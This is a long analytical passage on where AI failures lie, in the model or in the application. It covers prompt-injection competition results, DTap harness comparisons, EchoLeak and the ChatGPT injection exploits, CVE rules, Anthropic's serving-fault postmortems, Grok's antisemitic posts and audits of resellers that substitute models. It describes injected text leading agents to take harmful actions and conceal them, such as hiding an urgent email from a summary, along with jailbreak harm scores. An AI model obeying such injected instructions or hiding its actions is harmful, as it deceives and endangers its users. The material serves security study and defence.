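*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison, a public competition in which 464 participants attacked 13 models using the same 41 scenarios. Each scenario was an unfinished task, such as sorting email or fixing code, with one place where the participant could insert text. To win, participants generally had to make the model take a specified harmful action and conceal it in its final reply.

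Participants made about 272,000 attack attempts, of which 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates are not forecasts of real attacks. Participants could see the conversation before writing their text, which an outsider sending an email normally cannot. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The researchers hid the models' names, which should have prevented participants from targeting a particular company. Most models ran without extended reasoning, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of three exceptions, so the conditions were not quite equal. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, sells AI security testing, and employees of several model makers co-wrote the paper.

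*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) compares models and harnesses more directly. It includes tests of injected instructions in legal work, using several models in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, and in the model makers' own agent software. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | In OpenClaw | In its maker's own software |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 66.2% |
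| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.5% | 9.5% |

Replacing GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw reduced the success rate by 52.5 percentage points. Changing the harness around any one of these models altered the rate by no more than three. (The rates are much higher than in the competition, but the two studies aren't comparable, since the competition counted every failed experiment by its participants.)

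This is good evidence that the choice of model can matter a great deal. Some of the difference may come from extra filters that a provider runs behind its API, rather than from the weights. The shop couldn't change either, so the result supports the opposing case in both situations.

The harness had a small effect, but both columns are for general-purpose software, and a product with strict controls might give very different results. One of the most successful attacks, which redirected confidential emails to the wrong person, worked up to 88.2% of the time. A harness that could send confidential emails only to approved recipients would stop most of these attacks, whichever model it used.

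Attacks succeeded 30.9% of the time against a model listed as OSS-120B, about half the rate for the two GPT-5 models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* attributes this to the model's limited context, which caused it to miss some of the injected text. A low attack success rate therefore does not always mean that a model is good at recognising attacks.

The choice of attacker can distort comparisons too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests in which Gray Swan took 85 recordings of agents at work, inserted hostile text and replayed them on a new model. Shade, the attacking program, had trained against Claude models, so it may have been better at finding their weaknesses than those of other models. The report therefore advises caution about comparisons. Replaying a recording on a different model can also produce unexpected behaviour, since the new model might not have taken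 the same earlier steps.

Even with these reservations, test design alone is unlikely to explain differences as large as those in the table. A more resistant model would probably have made EchoLeak less reliable, but attackers can send many emails at almost no cost. As a rough illustration, suppose an attacker emails 10,000 Copilot users once each and Copilot retrieves every email. The attack would work on 850 people at the competition's highest success rate and on 50 at the lowest. If Copilot could not load the image, this route would fail for all 10,000.

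But blocking the image only stops data from leaving the company. In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and a fake marketing email tells it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Blocking outgoing data would not help, because no data leaves the company. The developer also can't remove the assistant's permission to mark messages as read, because it needs that permission for its ordinary work. The developer could require the user to confirm each change, but for an assistant that handles hundreds of emails a day, a model that ignores the fake email would be far more practical.

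Prompt injection is therefore best understood as a fault shared between the model and the application. The application's design determines how much damage a successful injection can do, and the model's maker has the most influence on how often injections succeed. Developers can make some harms, such as EchoLeak's, impossible without changing the model, but they depend largely on the model's judgement to prevent others.

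The competition also partly supports NVIDIA's view that injection is a general weakness of language models. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. But the researchers also published 95 successful attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, that did not work on any of the closed models, so some weaknesses are evidently more specific than NVIDIA suggests.

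### How current rules treat AI flaws

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set out the official criteria, and the current version took effect on 25 August. A numbering authority is an organisation that may assign CVE identifiers, often for its own products, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. The authority responsible for a product has the first chance to decide whether a flaw in it qualifies. If it declines to list a flaw that is already public, a higher body in the programme must decide for itself.

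The rules forbid authorities from deciding solely on the basis that a product uses AI. A blanket exclusion of models would therefore break the rules. NVIDIA's argument mostly avoids this problem because it is about the nature of the weaknesses and allows for exceptions.

NVIDIA also describes CVEs as a way to track distinct, fixable weaknesses. Under the CVE rules, authorities use separate fixes to decide how many identifiers to assign, but they are to assign one whether or not a fix exists. Prompt injection therefore can't be excluded just because nobody can fully fix it in a model.

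A different rule makes a model-level entry less likely. Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" method of detection or protection does not normally count as finding a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw. The rule probably covers filters like the one that missed the EchoLeak email. It might also cover training a model to resist injection, because this only makes attacks less likely to succeed.

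The most relevant rule concerns products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions. If there is a secure way to use those functions, each product that uses them insecurely gets its own identifier. If there is no secure way, all the affected products share a single identifier. Authorities that are unsure should assign separate identifiers.

For EchoLeak, the rule supports an entry for Copilot, since Microsoft could use the same model securely by blocking the route through which data left. The fake marketing email is a harder case, because there may be no fully secure way to build an assistant with today's models if it has to read strangers' messages and act on the mailbox without supervision. One could then argue for a single identifier, but it would describe language models in general and wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

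The rules largely match NVIDIA's position on poisoned weights. Authorities may treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to include a backdoor. The rules also favour disclosure in unclear cases, since an authority that cannot reach a clear decision after a genuine effort should assign an identifier.

So far, people in the CVE Program have leaned towards NVIDIA's position. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft guide by the programme's AI working group, which covered prompt injection and malicious model files. The group emphasised that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. Microsoft's practice has been consistent with this. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes a second injection flaw, from October 2025, which also has Copilot as its affected product and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

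Microsoft's severity guidelines are broader than NVIDIA's proposal. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* counts model theft, training data leaks and poisoning as types of vulnerability. Injected text counts only if it substantially changes the model's behaviour. The flaw is out of scope if the altered reply affects only the attacker, and its severity rises if the reply reaches other users. These guidelines fit EchoLeak well, because an attacker's text changed the answer to another user's question.

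This approach lets Microsoft rate the harm to users without first agreeing with OpenAI on whether the model or the application was at fault. But the guidelines apply to Microsoft's own products, so they do not help when a weakness affects many companies that use the same model.

The EchoLeak record also shows that a shared fault is hard to describe in the catalogue's standard terms. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both judged the attack easy and the loss of confidentiality high, but they disagreed on whether the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and whether the attacker could alter any data.

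The flaw's classification has also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record held by Spain's national cyber security institute, lists it as command injection. The current version of the record uses a broader category, for output that a program passes to another component without making it safe. This category better describes the later steps of the attack, in which Copilot passed the model's reply to a browser that acted on it.

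A CVE entry typically lists the versions of a product that have a flaw. This works well for faults that a version either has or lacks, but susceptibility to injection is a matter of degree and depends on the attacker and the task. The shop would learn more about which model to rent from the results of a regular, independent test than from a CVE identifier. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter, which would partly meet this need.

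### Two ChatGPT flaws from autumn 2026

In September 2026, the security vendor Check Point reported a way for one ChatGPT user to read another's email. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, OpenAI ran each user's code in a separate container, a closed-off computing environment. The containers could not contact each other directly, but they shared an internal service for installing software. One account's container could leave notes there that other accounts' containers could read.

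This lack of separation was an ordinary application-level fault that a different model would not have removed. But stealing email also required a prompt injection to make the victim's ChatGPT check the shared service, follow the instructions there and leave the stolen data for collection. A model that refused those instructions would have stopped the demonstrated attack. Like EchoLeak, the attack relied on weaknesses in both the application and the model. OpenAI blocked it by taking the internal service out of use.

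A flaw reported the following month is a clearer example of an application failing without any error by the model. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how a team at the company Parameter used a shared conversation to take over ChatGPT accounts. A signed-in victim only had to open the link to the conversation. The attacker's code could then list the victim's conversations, read private ones and send their contents elsewhere.

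ChatGPT can display small web pages that people create in a conversation, and it runs them in an isolated frame to keep them away from the user's account. A separate component on the main page, used for graphs, accepted messages without checking where they came from. Code from the isolated frame could use that component, along with other weaknesses in the page's protections, to run with the victim's login.

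The model had written the small web page at the attacker's request, which is a normal task for it. It didn't treat a document as an instruction, and the attack on the victim's account didn't depend on any decision by a model. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not have fixed the page. A website with no AI could have the same fault if it displayed visitors' code beside their private accounts.

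OpenAI rated the report P1 for severity and fixed the flaw on 26 October. It fully controlled both the page and the model, so no other company shared the blame. It paid the finders $5,000, which Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considered rather low for such a serious vulnerability.

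## Complaints about Claude's quality that were traced to faults outside the model

In August 2025, Claude users began to complain that its answers had got worse. More complaints followed in March 2026, mostly about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each time, Anthropic investigated for weeks, found three separate faults, none of them in a model's weights, and published an account of them.

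These were reliability faults with no attacker involved. The diagnostic problem is the same as in a security incident, because the user sees only a bad answer and somebody has to work out which layer caused it. If the shop's assistant stops following its instructions, the cause could be a prompt injection in a customer's email or a bug that deleted the instructions. Anthropic struggled to diagnose the faults even though it could examine every layer, since it trains the weights, runs an inference service and writes Claude Code's harness.

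### Three serving faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI or Anthropic's own service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes what went wrong on the servers.

From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version that could accept a million tokens of context. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers misrouted many more, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. A user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one person could get a series of poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message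 misrouted.

On 25 August, Anthropic put a faulty configuration on some of its TPU servers. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a reply to an English question could contain a Thai word, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault was in how the servers chose the next word. Separate software picks each token from the probabilities that the weights give. To save time, Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the most probable tokens and should make mistakes only among the improbable ones. Because of a bug in the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chip, the shortcut sometimes dropped the most probable token. Suppose the shop's assistant has written "Your parcel will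 arrive on" and the weights give "Tuesday", the correct day, a probability of 90%. If the shortcut drops "Tuesday", the customer gets the wrong day.

An earlier workaround had hidden this bug. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared because two parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, and engineers added a workaround. Near 0.4, the 16-bit format has steps of about 0.002, so it rounds probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008 to the same value, while 32-bit arithmetic keeps them distinct. In late August 2025, engineers corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed the compiler bug. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, though it could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4.

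The effects on users of the same model differed by platform because Anthropic had deployed the faulty settings and code to particular groups of servers. Neither TPU fault reached Bedrock or Vertex AI. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Ordinary monitoring counts failed requests, so it misses requests that succeed but return a bad answer. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) calls these failures silent and estimates that they take from a day to several weeks to detect. By contrast, Anthropic's status page *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a rise in failed requests on 27 November and a fix six minutes after the first entry.

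Anthropic's own quality tests missed the 2025 faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The compiler bug also appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the work, because they limit when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. The engineers therefore had many complaints but few of the failing exchanges they needed to reproduce the faults. Loosening the rules would be a poor remedy because it would expose the kind of customer data that thieves took from Drift's clients. When users complained about Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the company tried a narrower remedy. It expanded the tool's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation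 to the exact hardware that had processed it (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*).

Anthropic's public account changed as it learned more. In its first notice, quoted in Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (2025), Anthropic blamed a software rollout that had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. On 9 September, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), described two bugs in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. It added Opus 3 on 12 September and linked to the full postmortem on 17 September. These notices seem to have been honest, but anyone who read only the first would have missed most of the problem.

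### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the 2026 faults to product changes that affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for developers) and Claude Cowork, another of its agent products. The API was unaffected, so the shop's assistant would have avoided all three faults if it called the API directly, but might not have if it was built with the Agent SDK.

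On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Reasoning effort controls how long a model works through a problem before it answers. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. Anthropic made the change deliberately, knowing from its tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results. Users could change the setting, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

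On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code in a way that was meant to speed up old sessions. Anthropic keeps a processed copy of a recent conversation to avoid processing the whole text again for each message, and it discards the copy after a period of inactivity. When a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, leaving less text to process. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. The model had less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The deletions also made the stored copies useless, which Anthropic thinks is why some users used up their allowances so quickly. Anthropic fixed the bug, which affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, on 10 April.

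On 16 April, alongside the new Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It allowed 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and found that the limit lowered both Opus models' scores by 3% on one evaluation. It withdrew the limit on 20 April.

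Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from the length limit, because the original evaluations were too narrow. The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. Many employees were using a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic later asked its models to review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the surrounding code to read, while Opus 4.6 did not. This was easier than catching the bug beforehand, because Anthropic already knew which changes to check.

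Anthropic described sessions left idle for an hour as a corner case, but they can be normal for the heaviest users, even if testers rarely create them. Willison (2026) reports in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open as he wrote, and estimates that he spends more time in old sessions than in new ones.

### Comparisons that separate the layers

The table gives a comparison for each fault. Anthropic reported making the comparisons for the compiler error, the effort setting and the length limit. The other three are inferred from how the faults worked.

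| Fault | Layer | Symptom | Who was affected | Revealing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting, from 5 August 2025 | Inference service | Poor answers, often throughout a session | Sonnet 4 users, mostly on Anthropic's own service | The same prompt on both groups of servers |
| Corrupted output, from 25 August 2025 | Inference service | Stray foreign characters and syntax errors | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 users on Anthropic's service | The same prompt with the old and new configuration |
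| Compiler error, from late August 2025 | Inference service | Likely words missing from the choice | Haiku 3.5 users, possibly some on Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The same calculation on a TPU and an ordinary processor |
| Lower effort, 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Harness setting | Less thorough work | Claude Code users on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | The same tasks at high and medium effort |
| Lost reasoning, 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Harness history | Forgetfulness and repetition | Users of the same two models who resumed old sessions | A fresh session and one left for over an hour |
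| Length limit, 16 to 20 April 2026 | System prompt | Lower coding quality | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | The prompt with and without the limit |

An outside developer could have made some of these comparisons. One developer who replied to a post by Claude Code's lead, Boris Cherny (bcherny on Hacker News), had lost perhaps a day's work before learning of the new default. After switching to maximum effort, the developer had no more terrible sessions. This was one person's impression, but the developer changed only one setting.

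For the 2026 faults, the most useful test was to run the same tasks through Claude Code and through the API with a simple harness. Both runs need the same model and an explicit effort level. They also need an earlier result for comparison, because two harnesses rarely score the same even when neither is faulty. In an invented example, the API route solves 70% of a developer's tasks in both February and April, while Claude Code drops from 74% to 66%, which would point to the harness. A developer would need to save the model, harness, effort level and version for each run, as Snorkel AI's public coding leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, does.

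This test would not have isolated the 2025 faults, because Claude Code and the API relied on the same faulty servers. Comparing Anthropic's API with Bedrock would have been better, but it could have taken many requests. When 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a developer has to send about 375 independent requests for a 95% chance that at least one is misrouted. In the worst hour, 18 would have been enough. Repeated messages in one session aren't independent, because they tended to go to the same server. A misrouted request might also still get a good answer.

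Small tests are also too noisy to reveal small faults. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes an outside tracker that runs 50 coding tasks a day through Claude Code. The tracker treats a change in score as more than chance only if it reaches about 13.8 percentage points over 50 tasks, or 2.3 points over 1,400 tasks. Detecting a three-point drop would take roughly 800 tasks, or 16 days of testing, but Anthropic withdrew the length limit after four days.

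Benchmark comparisons can easily mislead. On 12 April 2026, for example, the testing group BridgeMind posted a widely shared claim that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its benchmark. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the earlier run had 6 tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. By Anthropic's dates, none of the three Claude Code faults was active on the day of BridgeMind's post.

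Cheaper methods look for any change in a model's output, without judging whether it is worse. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of the scores that 189 API endpoints gave to possible next tokens. The checks found 37 suspected changes over more than four months. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius added that it made changes regularly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* does not need these scores. It uses "border inputs", prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied, so a tiny change in the model can alter which one appears. If the API passes such a test while the product gets worse, the fault is more likely to be in the harness. But a handful of test prompts would probably miss a fault that affects one request in 125.

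### What users' logs showed

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, based her complaint of 2 April on 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls, which was better evidence than most complainants had. According to VentureBeat, she reported that Claude had gone from studying code before editing it to editing straight away, and that the model's estimated reasoning had fallen sharply from February.

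In his reply, Cherny attributed the problem mainly to two product changes, the lower default effort and a February switch that let Opus 4.6 decide how long to think. He also noted that a new setting kept the model's reasoning out of saved logs, which could have distorted Laurenzo's estimate. He did not mention the bug that was still deleting old reasoning. Having a plausible explanation for the complaints may have made it harder for Anthropic to notice another cause.

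InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the symptoms Laurenzo reported as a close match for the three faults that Anthropic eventually named. The dates fit less well, because Laurenzo dated much of the fall in reasoning to before the end of February, and the earliest of the three changes came on 4 March. The difference may be due to the missing log entries or to the February switch, which Anthropic's postmortem does not discuss.

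### xAI's explanation for Grok's posts

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI also put the fault outside its model, blaming an update to code upstream of the chatbot in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI said the update had been live for 16 hours from late on 7 July and had brought back outdated instructions. The company tested the instructions separately and identified the harmful lines, which told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human.

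xAI stressed that the update was "independent of the underlying language model", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This may be true of the update, but the model could still have been partly at fault. The quoted lines contain no instruction to praise Hitler. The weights determined what Grok wrote in response to them, and by xAI's account the lines led Grok to ignore its "core values". Giving the same lines and posts to other companies' models would show how much the weights contributed, but xAI described no such test. If the other models did not respond in the same way, the fault was shared between prompt and model, much as it is in prompt injection.

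xAI's earlier statements had also suggested other causes. On 8 July, a statement from Grok's account mentioned training and updating the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The next day, Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. Before xAI gave its full explanation, Czopek (2025) wrote in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that training had probably played a part. Czopek also noted that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions days before the posts, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

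### Checking a company's account of its own fault

A company that blames its servers or its prompt protects its model's reputation, and the model is usually its most valuable product. Such an explanation can still be correct, and Anthropic admitted some embarrassing mistakes in its postmortems, but outsiders need evidence they can test.

Public code can let an outsider find a fault that a careful internal search missed, as the Codex case shows. OpenAI's investigation in October 2025 found several small faults, including slightly worse results on older hardware and a bug that made replies switch language in under 0.25% of sessions, but no single large cause. In January 2026, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the outside developer johnzfitch, described a fault that had been present throughout that investigation. Since a release on 1 October, Codex had been removing settings that some users'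 programs needed to find fast mathematical libraries. One calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. The developer could find the cause because Codex's code is public, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. The fault affected only some computers, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's conclusion.

Outsiders can check only part of Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic published exact dates, version numbers and the wording of the length limit, and it gave the compiler's engineers a short program that reproduced the error. However, it did not name the evaluation whose score fell by 3% or say how large that evaluation was, and the misrouting figures come from logs that outsiders cannot see. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether Claude Code's default effort returned to high for individual subscribers on 7 April. VentureBeat's summary of the changelog for that date lists several groups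 that received the change, including Team and Enterprise customers, but not individual subscribers. Anthropic's postmortem gives the same date without mentioning any limit on who received it.

Anthropic's claim about its motives is the hardest to verify. It wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models", but many users suspected it of lowering quality to save computing power. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) quotes the company's admission that demand had stretched its infrastructure. All three changes in 2026 were meant to reduce the amount of text its models had to process or write. That fits the suspicion, but it equally fits Anthropic's stated aims of faster replies and longer-lasting allowances, and the reasoning bug increased the processing needed. An independent tester could check whether answers got worse at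 busy times by comparing hourly quality scores with server load, but this would not show why a company had chosen a particular default.

The assurance about intentional degradation also needed an exception within two months. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would give less effective help with building frontier AI models, and that these safeguards would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The methods included altering the prompt and adjusting the model's internal calculations. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) objected that developers could not tell whether a bad answer came from a model error or a hidden restriction. Anthropic put the share of developers affected at 0.03%, but any developer working on AI software might wonder whether they were among them. Two days later, *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged'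 researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported that the company was retreating from the policy. The revised safeguard visibly passes such requests to an Opus model.

Providers could help settle many of these disputes by labelling each reply with the model version, effort level, system-prompt version and group of servers that produced it. Customers could then sort their bad answers by label. With such labels, users might have noticed in August 2025 that the poor answers from Sonnet 4 came mostly from one group of servers, and Anthropic's engineers would not have had to read anyone's conversations to find this out. The labels would work only if they were accurate, so someone outside the company would still have to check a sample against its server logs.

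## Resold model access that does not serve the model it names

Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026 were accidents, and its customers still got the model they had asked for. Customers of an unofficial reseller can't be sure they are getting the right model. The reseller decides where to send each request and returns the answer under the name of the model the customer paid for, so the customer may never find out if a cheaper model wrote it.

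### The market for unofficial access

High prices and regional bans create demand for resold access, as they do for stolen keys. OpenAI's API is not directly accessible from China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic bars sales in regions it does not support. In China, the resellers are called "transfer stations". They pool many accounts behind one server, called a relay, as do the LLM Mixers that sell access through stolen keys. The relay issues its own keys to customers, so the model provider cannot tell who or where they are (Markovic, 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past...*).

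Some of the accounts are fraudulent. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* quotes Anthropic's report that one network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts. Markovic describes research by the security vendor Team Cymru, which found that account sellers exploit promotional offers and may also use stolen credentials. The most common relay software can also convert a subscription into API access. These sources help explain the discounts. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that Claude tokens sell for as little as 10% of the usual price.

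Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning, and its count later passed 80,000. It counted servers rather than businesses, and some may serve only a few people. The trade is fairly open. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

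Amazon Bedrock also stands between the customer and the model's maker, but a known company runs it under published terms, and customers can find out where their requests go. Routing services such as OpenRouter offer many models through one address and disclose which provider is behind each. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use routers to manage keys, reduce costs and switch models when one fails. Some companies run the routing software themselves, with their own keys.

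*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow API" for a service that lacks these safeguards. It sells proprietary models using its own credentials, gets around regional limits and does not document its upstream route. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services studied. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers revised the paper, which first appeared in March 2026.

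### An audit of three resellers

The researchers found these services through academic papers. Among papers with public code from two 2024 conferences, they identified 92 projects that used language-model APIs, and 21 (23%) sent requests to at least one reseller. They then searched GitHub for the resellers' web addresses, which led to more projects and resellers. They ended up with 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

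Zhang and colleagues tested eight models through each of three popular services, which they called A, E and H, giving 24 endpoints to compare with the official APIs. They checked the models' identities with LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends carefully chosen questions, turns the answers into a numerical profile and finds the closest profile in a library of known models.

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) were closest to a model other than the one advertised. Another three (12.5%) matched the right model, but their distance from its profile was more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

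| Sold as | Closest match | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier version of DeepSeek V3 | A |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |

False alarms are unlikely to explain 11 failures. When the researchers tried LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged endpoints serving the named model 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints that all served the named model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

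But only six of the 11 matches were to a clearly weaker model. A reseller trying to save money would have no obvious reason to serve GPT-5 to someone who had paid for GPT-5-mini. LLMmap may have misidentified closely related models in such cases, because the researchers' own endpoints did not include GPT-5-mini or GPT-4o-mini.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop in quality, even though the fingerprint check, LLMmap, identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers. On MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, it scored 83.82% through Google's API and about 37% through each reseller. On a legal test, it scored 40 to 43 points lower through the resellers than through Google.

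Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model but limited how long it could reason, to save money. Their results on AIME 2025, a maths contest, fit this explanation poorly. Reasoning should matter at least as much there as on the medical questions, but the resellers' answers did not differ significantly from Google's. With only 30 problems, however, the statistical test may have missed a difference. All three resellers also agreed with Google on almost the same share of the medical questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%. That suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier, but the data cannot confirm it.

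The researchers also scored how harmful the models' replies were, from 0 to 1, under attacks meant to get round their safety training. When an attack disguised requests by reversing their characters, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and 0.67–0.68 through the resellers. When another attack encoded the requests, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through service A. Because both GPT-5-mini scores are close to zero, the evidence that resold models can seem safer is much stronger than the evidence that they can seem more dangerous.

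### Different behaviour, evidence of substitution and proof

A lower score shows only that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one. Zhang and colleagues report evidence of substitution only when a fingerprint matches a specific other model. Even then they do not call it proof, because fingerprints are probabilistic. They use the term "deceptive model claim" for an endpoint sold under one name but with another model's fingerprint, and add that this does not establish the operator's intent.

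When services A and E were tested for GPT-5, their fingerprints were closest to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But their accuracy on AIME 2025 was only two to eight points below OpenAI's, a much smaller gap than the researchers would expect from such a model. A stronger model that was not in the library may have written the answers, or GPT-5 may have answered under unusual instructions. The fingerprints are therefore better evidence that the endpoints behaved differently from the official GPT-5 than that they ran GLM-4-9B.

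Anyone outside the service cannot prove which model produced a reply, because the reseller controls the replies and everything attached to them, including the model's name. Proof would have to come from inside the service, for example from the reseller's routing records or from hardware that can certify which program it ran.

### The audit as a statistical test

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, express the problem formally. The advertised model gives each possible answer *y* to a prompt *x* with some probability, P_spec(*y* | *x*). The service actually gives it with probability P_actual(*y* | *x*). The auditor tests the null hypothesis that the service is honest:

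P_actual(*y* | *x*) = P_spec(*y* | *x*) for every prompt *x* that the auditor might send.

The alternative is that the two differ for at least some prompts. A careful cheat might send only a share *s* of requests to a cheaper model, P_alt, in which case customers receive a mixture:

P_actual = (1 − *s*) P_spec + *s* P_alt.

As *s* falls, the mixture becomes harder to distinguish from the real model, but the reseller also saves less money.

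An honest service can fail the test because the null hypothesis is strict. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services running open-weight models, with random sampling turned off, and never got exactly the same outputs as from their own copies. Different chips, different software or an extra system prompt can change an answer, so a failed test doesn't identify the cause of the difference.

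Auditors see only samples of answers, which they can compare in several ways. One is a two-sample test called model equality testing. Auditors collect answers to the same prompts from the official API and the reseller, then count the positions where each pair of answers has the same token. If one model wrote all the answers, a pair with one from each source should be as similar, on average, as a pair from a single source. The test statistic is the average similarity among official answers, plus the average among reseller answers, minus twice the average for pairs with one answer from each source. To judge whether the statistic is unusually large, a program shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates it.

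This test is good at detecting complete replacement by a very different model but poor at detecting subtler changes. Cai and colleagues tried it on large Llama models and versions compressed to 8-bit numbers. It did no better than chance when the compressed version wrote 20% of the answers. For smaller models, it detected even complete replacement by the compressed version less than 20% of the time. In the reseller audit, it found no significant difference between the official Gemini 2.5 Pro and service A's version on AIME 2025, even though service A's accuracy was 40 points lower.

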